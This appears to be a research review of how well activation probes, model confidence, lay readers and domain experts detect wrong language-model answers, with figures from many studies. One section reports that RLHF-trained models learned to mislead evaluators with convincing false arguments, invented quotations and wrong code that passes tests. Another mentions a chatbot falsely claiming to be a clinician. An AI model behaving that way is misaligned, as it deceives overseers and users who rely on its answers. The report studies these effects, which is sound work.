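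| TriviaQA, Fanar1-9B | 0.774 | 0.672 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma3-12B | 0.806 | 0.631 | 0.818 |
| Mathematics, Fanar1-9B | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.699 |
| Mathematics, Gemma3-12B | 0.683 | 0.779 | 0.786 |

On average, the probe beat token probability by 0.165 on TruthfulQA and 0.081 on mathematics, but by only 0.005 on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, so a model's wrong answers there often have high probability, and a probe can add the most. But the probe may also have learned to recognize trick questions, which would be of little use elsewhere.

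Probes seem to have a larger advantage over stated confidence. Cencerrado and colleagues tested both on TriviaQA in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe, which uses only the question, had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.83, while the models' stated confidence had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.64. Some of this gap is due to how poor stated confidence was in these models. In the newer reasoning models described earlier, a single stated confidence had an average AUC of about 0.7.

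Kumaran and colleagues report much higher figures, but for a different task. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, state its confidence and then judge whether each answer was correct. Token probability predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.76 and stated confidence with 0.74. A probe at the line break after the answer predicted the model's later yes-or-no verdict, rather than actual correctness, with an AUC of 0.986. The model rejected only 32% of its wrong answers (the hit rate) and 2% of its correct ones (the false alarm rate). The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with actual correctness.

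The same experiment gives some evidence that the model's internal activity held information its outputs lacked. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. A probe weakly predicted which changes would succeed (AUC 0.614), while token probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict together did no better than chance (0.475).

### Transfer to other tasks

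A probe is trained on one set of questions, but users ask about other things. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the best score computed from the model's outputs, which needs no training. Even this comparison favored the probes, because it counted a reversed signal as a success, so an AUC of 0.3 became 0.7. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

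Cencerrado and colleagues found the same pattern with probes trained on TriviaQA:

| Test questions | AUC across six models |
|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 |

Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on it, so the activations contain a usable signal for those problems, but it differs from the signal that probes learn from trivia.

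Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes outperformed correctness probes on tasks absent from the training data, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUC depending on the model. The two were about equal on familiar tasks. The researchers suggest that a correctness probe can learn shortcuts specific to its training data, such as which subjects the model is bad at, whereas uncertainty is a property of the model itself.

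### What do probes detect?

A probe with a high AUC may be detecting some correlate of correctness in the training data rather than correctness itself, and researchers disagree about what that correlate is.

#### Question difficulty

Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that detected only a question's difficulty would score well at flagging errors without detecting anything about the particular answer.

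*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes rely on information private to a model by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations. If probes rely on such information, the other model's activations should be a poor substitute, but they worked about as well. On factual questions, the AUC of a model's own probe was between 0.014 lower and 0.021 higher than that of the best probe on a different model. A model's own probe had no advantage on mathematics questions either.

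One possible reason is that the models mostly failed on the same questions. They agreed in about 80% of factual cases, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a model's own probe had a small advantage in factual cases, of up to 0.034 when averaged over layers, but still none in mathematics. They take this as evidence of private knowledge. The advantage isn't much use for catching errors, though, because the published figures imply that the model's own probe had an AUC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on these questions.

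One reply in defense of probes comes from Cencerrado and colleagues, who compared their probe with a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate program. The text classifier did better on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but the probe nearly always did better on other factual datasets. The researchers conclude that activations contain information about the model's own abilities that the question's wording lacks. But another model's activations might have transferred just as well, so the result is compatible with that of Ashuach and colleagues.

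The stronger reply compares different answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and let the probe choose one. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual ways of choosing, including cases where the model mostly gave a wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. Question difficulty can't explain that. (Both Ashuach and colleagues and Cencerrado and colleagues took activations from the question alone, so their probes could not have told two answers apart.)

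Kirin's results are mixed. The study recorded the activations of a small model (2.6 billion parameters) over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. On synthetic logic puzzles, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. On a second set of puzzles, simple facts about the question combined with token probability did about as well as the probe. But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time.

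So the probe was detecting more than difficulty, but most of what it detected may also have been visible in the output. A second language model, trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens of visible text, did about as well. When several complete answers to a question were available, using the probe along with their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about which questions to leave unanswered.

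#### The model's own judgment

Models usually rate their correct answers as correct, and are more likely to rate their wrong answers as wrong. A probe trained on correctness might therefore be detecting how the model would rate its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The difference matters most for false beliefs, which are wrong answers that the model would rate as correct.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether each answer was correct. Lu kept the answers on which the model's judgment was clear. The important cases are those in which the model approves a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. In one example, a model answers that 14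 × 14 is 197 and then gives an 86% probability that this is correct. A probe that detects correctness should give the rejected correct answers higher scores than the approved wrong ones.

Lu computed the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers in one subject and used it to score the conflict cases (approved wrong answers and rejected correct ones) in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the wrong answers tended to score higher than the correct ones, with AUCs for this reversed order between 0.567 and 0.874. For these cases, it would have been better to flag the high-scoring answers than the low-scoring ones.

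Lu then tried to split the signal into a part associated with the model's judgment and a part associated with correctness. The judgment part carried over to the other subject in every case, with AUCs of 0.572 to 0.928 for predicting the model's verdict. The correctness part had AUCs of 0.167 to 0.441 for predicting correctness, all below the roughly 0.5 expected by chance, so it probably still contained some of the model's judgment. The pattern remained when Lu controlled for the length and probability of the answers.

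Lu deliberately made these tests hard for probes by selecting cases where correctness and judgment conflict, and did not estimate how common such cases are in ordinary use. Lu also used simple differences between averages, and a probe fitted to a particular task might do better. But even within the same subject, the correctness part beat chance in only one of eight tests.

*Not One Belief* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that the direction used by an accuracy probe was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence. If so, a correctness probe does more than reproduce the confidence a model would state. But the paper also found that, in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept, so the score was closer to a measure of the model's commitment to an answer than of whether the answer was true.

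Most plausibly, probes detect a mixture of all three, in proportions that depend on the training data and the token. That would explain why they can pick the right answer from a varied set of samples but fail on false beliefs. It also fits the earlier finding that probes do worse on errors the model repeats in every sample.

### Who can use probes

Anyone can build a probe for a model whose weights are public, but users of a commercial model depend on the provider to run one and show them the score. Each model also needs its own probe, trained on that model's activations and preferably on labelled answers from the task it will be used for.

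For those with access to a model's activations, running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has already produced them. Probes are therefore attractive for checking every answer, including long ones for which repeated sampling would take a lot of computation. The published tests described here cover models with at most 70 billion parameters, mostly on short factual or mathematical questions, so they are limited evidence of how well probes work on the strongest models of late 2026.

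## How do readers compare with the model's own confidence on the same answers?

Token probabilities, repeated samples and probes draw on information that a chatbot's users rarely see. A reader has only the text of the reply and their own knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues scored people and a confidence signal on the same answers.

### Readers of ordinary explanations

The study used three models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The third model answered short trivia questions. The paper calls it GPT-4o, but it was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The researchers chose 350 exam questions across ten subjects for each of the first two models, and 336 trivia questions for the third.

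Each model's confidence came from its token probabilities. For exam questions, this was the probability of the chosen letter, rescaled so that the four options' probabilities added up to 1. For trivia questions, it was P(True).

Next, the researchers gave each model its own answer and asked for an explanation. In the first experiment, 122 people recruited online read these explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, without seeing the model's probabilities. Each person judged 40 answers.

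| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |
| Calibration error, model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |

The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Here it was 0.14 to 0.19 in AUC. Suppose, with the same bell-curve assumption as before, that both thresholds flag 15% of correct answers. The model's own probabilities, with an AUC of 0.75, would then catch about 47% of errors, roughly twice as many as a reader with an AUC of 0.59, who would catch about 24%.

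The calibration gap is the corresponding difference in how closely confidence matches accuracy. It was large on exam questions, mainly because readers were overconfident and often gave high ratings to answers from models that were right only about half the time. On trivia the calibration gap was just 0.024, partly because the model's own confidence was too low, but the discrimination gap was the widest of the three. Readers could estimate fairly well how often GPT-4o-mini was right, but they were poor at telling which answers were wrong.

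After rating an exam answer, participants also chose an answer themselves. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, the model had been right in 39% of cases and their replacement was right in 33%, so the changes slightly lowered accuracy. The models were right about half the time overall, so if a changed answer counts as a flag, participants flagged about 22% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones. These rates are close to what an AUC of 0.59 predicts.

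### Changing the wording and the length

The second experiment, with another 179 people, tested which features of an explanation readers respond to. The researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three lengths (long, short or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]"). For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Each participant saw only one version of any question.

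Wording had a strong effect. Readers gave the lowest ratings to "not sure" explanations and the highest to "sure" ones, for all three models.

Readers also rated answers with long explanations as more likely to be correct than answers with short ones, and rated those with no explanation lowest. But the longer explanations did not help them find errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favored no difference. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, so a reader could see "I am sure" attached to an answer in which the model's confidence was 40%.

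Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, using a subset of the ratings they had already collected. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. For an answer with 60% confidence, they kept only the ratings from people who had seen a "not sure" version.

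| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' AUC, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Readers' calibration error, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

Both gaps narrowed for every model, although readers were still worse than the model's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Another experiment, with 81 people, used a different prompt to rewrite the original explanations so that they sounded more or less certain. It produced similar AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

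These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the two cut-offs separately for each model to give the best results on the same data they reported. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than the 0.589 with ordinary explanations. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes the result as an improvement in users' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But no participant worked with matched wording throughout. People who did might learn to rely on it more or stop noticing it.

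The prompts could also change the argument along with the tone. One exam question asks what two carts share after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is velocity. When prompted to explain briefly why it was unsure of this answer, GPT-3.5 ended by supporting a different option. Some readers may therefore have reacted to a weaker argument as well as to the expressed doubt.

Matched wording helped participants recognize doubtful answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer.

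A later test found less benefit from hedging. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by the model's confidence, rewrote the justifications for the least confident ones to sound uncertain, and had other language models judge whether each answer was right. Varying the share of rewritten answers from none to all typically improved the judgments by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best share was usually either none or all. Hedging everything worked about as well as hedging only the doubtful answers. The two results are compatible because the language models in this test gave yes-or-no verdicts, and a hedge can lower a reader's probability estimate without changing the verdict.

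### How fair was the comparison?

The choice of questions affects the result. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, whereas models are highly confident about most ordinary questions. That could have made the model's signal look unusually good. For two of the three models, it did the opposite:

| AUC of the model's confidence | Selected questions | Full set |
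|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.78 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.85 |

The selection also made the trivia set much harder. GPT-4o-mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 questions in the larger sample but only 63% of the selected ones. Readers judged only the selected questions, so they might also have done better on the full set, where errors could be easier to spot.

The readers' AUC may be too low because the formula printed in the paper leaves out the half credit for ties. People tend to give round numbers, so ties are probably common in their ratings and rare in token probabilities. If the analysis followed the printed formula and a tenth of the pairs were tied, the readers' AUC would be 0.05 too low. But ties would have to make up nearly 30% of pairs to explain even the smallest gap between readers and the model. The readers' choices of answer, which don't depend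 on the formula, also show that they were similarly poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A more important limitation is that the readers were members of the public judging exam questions, some at a professional level. The researchers expected most of these readers to lack the relevant knowledge. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did not clearly do better. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others. But self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise, so this result is weak evidence about how specialists would do.

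The trivia instructions also told readers not to look anything up, which many real users could do in seconds. Search seems to help. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 560 people. Those given search results and those who searched for themselves both rated invented content as less accurate than people without search results did.

The explanations were one-sided because each model had to justify an answer it had already given. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why such explanations sound more certain than the model's probabilities warrant. Training on people's preferences may favor long, assured explanations because people like them. Also, once an answer is in the text, the model may produce the words most likely to follow it, which tend to support it. The experiments did not test either idea.

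#### Newer models

All three models are now old, and no one seems to have repeated the full comparison with a leading model from 2026. Recent studies do measure models' own confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. The AUC was 0.500 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterward. The second figure is similar to those of the older models and within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions. The AUC rose less after answering when the task was to recall facts.

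The model does not always have an advantage. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrow task, identifying which text came from a 17-year-old. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was −0.015 over 309 responses, which is effectively zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o it was negative, so they stated higher confidence when they were wrong. On this task, a reader who ignored those models' stated confidence would have lost nothing. (The study did not measure how well people do.)

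### Do explanations and reasoning help readers?

Many current models show users some of their reasoning, or a summary of it, which in principle gives readers more to check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether readers benefit. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not easily solve the problem, so they recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges.

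The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each participant judged eight of them, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different alongside the answers. The last column of the table gives an approximate AUC for each pair of rates, based on the same bell-curve assumption as before.

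| Shown with the answer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 46% | 25% | 0.66 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.61 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 42% | 26% | 0.62 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% | 0.65 |

Readers did barely better than chance when they saw only the answer. When they also saw an explanation of any kind, they did about as well as the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, or slightly better.

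Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides improve readers' judgment. The rates only partly support this. An argument in favor of the answer made readers accept more wrong answers (58% compared with 54%). But readers who saw the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than those who saw nothing, and they accepted many more correct ones. By this measure, the full reasoning helped as much as the two-sided arguments. It led readers to reject fewer correct answers, while the two-sided arguments also led them to reject more wrong ones.

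The study is too small to settle which format is best. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments, so chance alone could move it by around 10 percentage points. False alarms fell from 40% to 25% with the full reasoning, which is only just more than chance would easily explain. Chance could easily explain the differences in hit rate.

The benefit of an explanation seemed to depend on what the reader already knew. On problems that participants said they could answer immediately, 80% of their judgments were correct without an explanation and 62–79% were correct with one. On problems they said they could not solve, 47% were correct without an explanation and 51–59% with one. These subgroups are smaller still, but the pattern is plausible because someone who can already check the answer has little need for an explanation.

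Readers' sense of being helped was a poor guide to how accurately they judged answers. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were correct 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were correct 67% of the time. A confusing chain of reasoning may have been a useful warning, because most answers that came with one were wrong.

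#### Problems that readers can check

Readers judge answers much better when they can verify them. The undergraduates in Zhu and colleagues' study, who had passed a mathematics test to take part, judged about 84% of answers correctly without an explanation, compared with 53.8% for participants in Palod and colleagues' study. Half of the answers in each study were wrong, so guessing would have given 50%. The problems and participants differed, but the contrast suggests that being able to check the work matters far more than how the model explains it.

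Presentation can still affect how well people check a solution when they are able to check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, most with one planted error. Participants had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They detected 73.5% of errors when the steps appeared as ordinary text and 85.6% when the same steps appeared as an interactive diagram. They were also faster with the diagram, taking 58 seconds per problem instead of 65.

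The hit rates are hard to compare with those of other studies because the pool contained 450 flawed solutions and 50 correct ones. Someone who assumed that every solution had an error would usually have been right. Having to find the wrong step partly guards against this.

#### Errors planted in a chain of reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, also planted errors, but in moral reasoning, where readers have no calculation to redo. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text. For each one, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote a chain of reasoning leading to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers checked that the chains were sound, then left some intact and edited the others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 online workers saw one chain and said whether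 it contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning shown | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound (false alarms) | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, a missing step leaves nothing on the page for readers to find. Some readers may also not have called the omission an error because they thought the step too obvious to need stating. This weakness matters in practice because missing steps are common. The researchers found omissions in 56–68% of the unedited reasoning chains they examined from six models.

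Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did (3.12 versus 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report a flaw in the reasoning behind it. The study cannot show which caused which, since noticing a flaw could also make someone disagree with the verdict.

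Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Readers reported errors 50.4% of the time when it used words such as "might" and "possibly", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The researchers interpret this to mean that confident language makes readers less critical. But these averages appear to include the sound chains, on which reporting an error is a false alarm. A confident tone may therefore have made readers less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. The effect seemed strongest for missing steps, though, which suggests that the tone made readers miss at least some real errors.

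Six models also judged the same chains. They were rating another model's text, so the results don't measure GPT-4V's own confidence. Like the people, they were worst at detecting missing steps, catching 30–68% of them, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. The hit rate for missing steps depended heavily on the prompt. With a general request to look for errors, it was 31%, lower than the readers' 39%. A prompt that listed the three kinds of error raised it to 79%. The false alarm rate was 20% with both prompts. A third prompt, which asked specifically about missing steps, raised the hit rate to 90% but led to false alarms on half of the sound chains.

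People did much better in this study than in the tests with real wrong answers, but the tasks differ. Finding a flaw deliberately inserted into a sound text is likely easier than judging an answer that was wrong from the start, where the whole explanation supports the mistake.

### Does training make errors harder to spot?

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to improve their models. People rate a model's outputs, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, this training may reward answers that only look right.

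Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases.

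The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general ratings of chatbot replies. RLHF made evaluators approve more of the answers but barely changed how many were correct. The hit rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the drop.

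| | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | All wrong judgments before | All wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before. On the story questions they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

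The models' errors were less obvious after training. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward they were more consistent, and invented quotations and statistics looked more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas before training they usually failed the first one.

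Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, which did little better than chance at detecting the trained model's wrong programs. But they had built it from two contrasting replies to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" rather than from answers labelled right or wrong. The result therefore shows that a probe for deliberate deception did not transfer to ordinary errors, and it is weak evidence about the correctness probes described earlier.

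#### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the effect. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens but the training code cut them off after 482, so in most cases the model could not have known the answer. The reward models did not see the story and could score an argument only on how good it sounded, which is close to directly rewarding bluffing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the model gave the same letter on about 98% of questions.

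They then supplied the full story, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason step by step. This time its accuracy rose along with its reward. Cutting the stories short again in the new setup lowered accuracy sharply but did not bring back the original pattern, so the shortened text was not the only cause.

Wen and colleagues replied that many developers also shorten texts in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. They stand by their claim that the effect was unintended.

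The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which shortening affected only about 30% of the problem descriptions. So the human results are still good evidence that a model can learn to make errors that people find much harder to catch, even people with relevant skills and some time to check. They are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect would be as large.

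Zhu and colleagues used three language models as raters in place of people, and followed two small open models through successive stages of training. On school mathematics problems, they looked at wrong answers from Tulu 3.1 8B that a rater had accepted when it saw the answer alone. When the raters also saw the justification, they caught 71.7% of these errors when the model was at an early stage of post-training, but only 60.2% after it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to produce wrong answers that were harder to catch.

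Selection may explain part of that last pattern. A stronger model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so its remaining errors are on harder questions. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping errors according to whether a rater could catch them from the answer alone, but errors within each group can still differ greatly in difficulty.

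## Do domain experts spot wrong answers better than automated signals?

Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments lacked the knowledge to check the answers they were judging. Doctors reading about medicine and programmers reading code should do better, and in some studies they do. But specialists who read quickly miss many errors they have the training to recognize. It is still unclear whether experts beat automated confidence signals, because few studies seem to have scored both on the same answers.

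### Experts as the answer key

One reason for the shortage is that researchers usually need experts to establish which answers are wrong. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent experience read models' output on patient cases and marked hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). An error they all missed would count as correct, so this design can't measure how many errors experts miss.

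*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) comes closer to comparing experts with an automated signal. Experts audited 606 flags that an automated verifier had raised on answers about European cardiology guidelines. They confirmed 284 (47%) as hallucinations and attributed 235 to verifier mistakes. The other 87 reflected differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Flags were more reliable when repeated: 56% of items flagged in all four arms of the experiment were hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one. These figures cover only flagged answers, so they don't show what share of all wrong answers the verifier or the experts would catch.

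### Physicians reviewing drafts

Researchers who plant the errors themselves know where they are and can count the misses. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025, in a study described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They asked 20 practicing primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled medication name
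- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. Five noticed the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least another 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in.

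The physicians' hit rate is low, but it doesn't measure how well they could tell good drafts from bad ones, because there is no matching false alarm rate. For example, at a hit rate of 35%, and under the same bell-curve assumption as before, their AUC would be 0.81 if they wrongly objected to 5% of the sound drafts, 0.68 if they objected to 15%, and 0.5 if they objected to 35%. Counting edits to sound drafts would not give the false alarm rate, since doctors also edit for tone and length.

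Cardiologists did better in a randomized trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model from Google. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most hallucinations, and together they and AMIE produced fewer errors overall. The hallucinations may have been easier to spot than Biro and colleagues' planted errors. The cardiologists often called them mild, and in one example AMIE's response included a heart scan feature that was not in the scan report. The 6.5% counts only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so the true rate could be higher.

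### Does experience help?

A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, allows a rough estimate of both rates for specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. They reported how often the radiologists gave the right rating:

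| Radiologists' experience | Right rating, suggestion right | Right rating, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who gave the wrong rating next to a right suggestion had rejected good advice, which amounts to a false alarm. One who gave the right rating next to a wrong suggestion had rejected bad advice, which amounts to a hit. The inexperienced group's false alarm rate was therefore 20.3% and its hit rate at least 19.8%, for an implied AUC of about 0.50. The implied AUC was 0.56 for the moderately experienced group and 0.72 for the very experienced one. (These are minimum values, because a radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating.)

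Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The 0.72 can't be fairly compared with the AUCs of token probabilities or probes, which come from entirely different material. The radiologists were also deciding whether to adopt a suggestion rather than estimating whether it was correct. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the test were wrong, which may be far from the error rate of a real product.

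Other medical studies had similar results. In a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, summarized in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, participants were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often than specialists do. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and the benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased.

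Experts have a harder time spotting wrong answers when the model knows more than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The trial measured how well physicians answered, not how well they flagged wrong answers, but as in Xu and colleagues' data, an expert's disagreement with a more accurate model is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

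### What experts know to check

Many errors in specialist answers are close to the truth. Of the 59 distinct items that the cardiology audit confirmed as hallucinations, 42% had a wrong numerical threshold, 24% had the wrong logic or strength of recommendation, and another 14% misreported the formal class or evidence level of a recommendation. A lay reader has little reason to suspect a slightly wrong threshold, but a cardiologist may remember the right figure or at least know that it matters enough to look up.

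When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they pay particular attention to details that can change a patient's care. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, they frequently corrected names, medication doses and details of tests and procedures. They also moved, shortened and reorganized a lot of text that may have been accurate.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a classifier that uses features based on domain expertise to check a mental health chatbot's replies. In one reply, the chatbot claimed to be a mental health professional who had worked with many people. A language model acting as judge gave the reply a score of only 2 for hallucination, while the classifier gave a probability of 1.0. But the classifier gave a probability of only 0.0005 when the chatbot made the same false claim by suggesting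 talking to a mental health professional and adding "(like me)". A person who noticed those two words would need little clinical training to recognize the error.

### Reading speed and time to verify

Even experts can't find some errors by reading the answer alone. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI-written summary of a patient's record attributed an increase in diabetes medication to the condition getting worse, which is an ordinary reason to raise a dose. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the initial amount, and that the relevant blood test had not yet been repeated.

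Checking every statement this way takes a lot of work for each error found. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Of these, 1.47% contained a hallucination, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. A reviewer would therefore check about 68 sentences for each hallucination and 155 for each serious one. (Omissions were more common, at 3.45%.)

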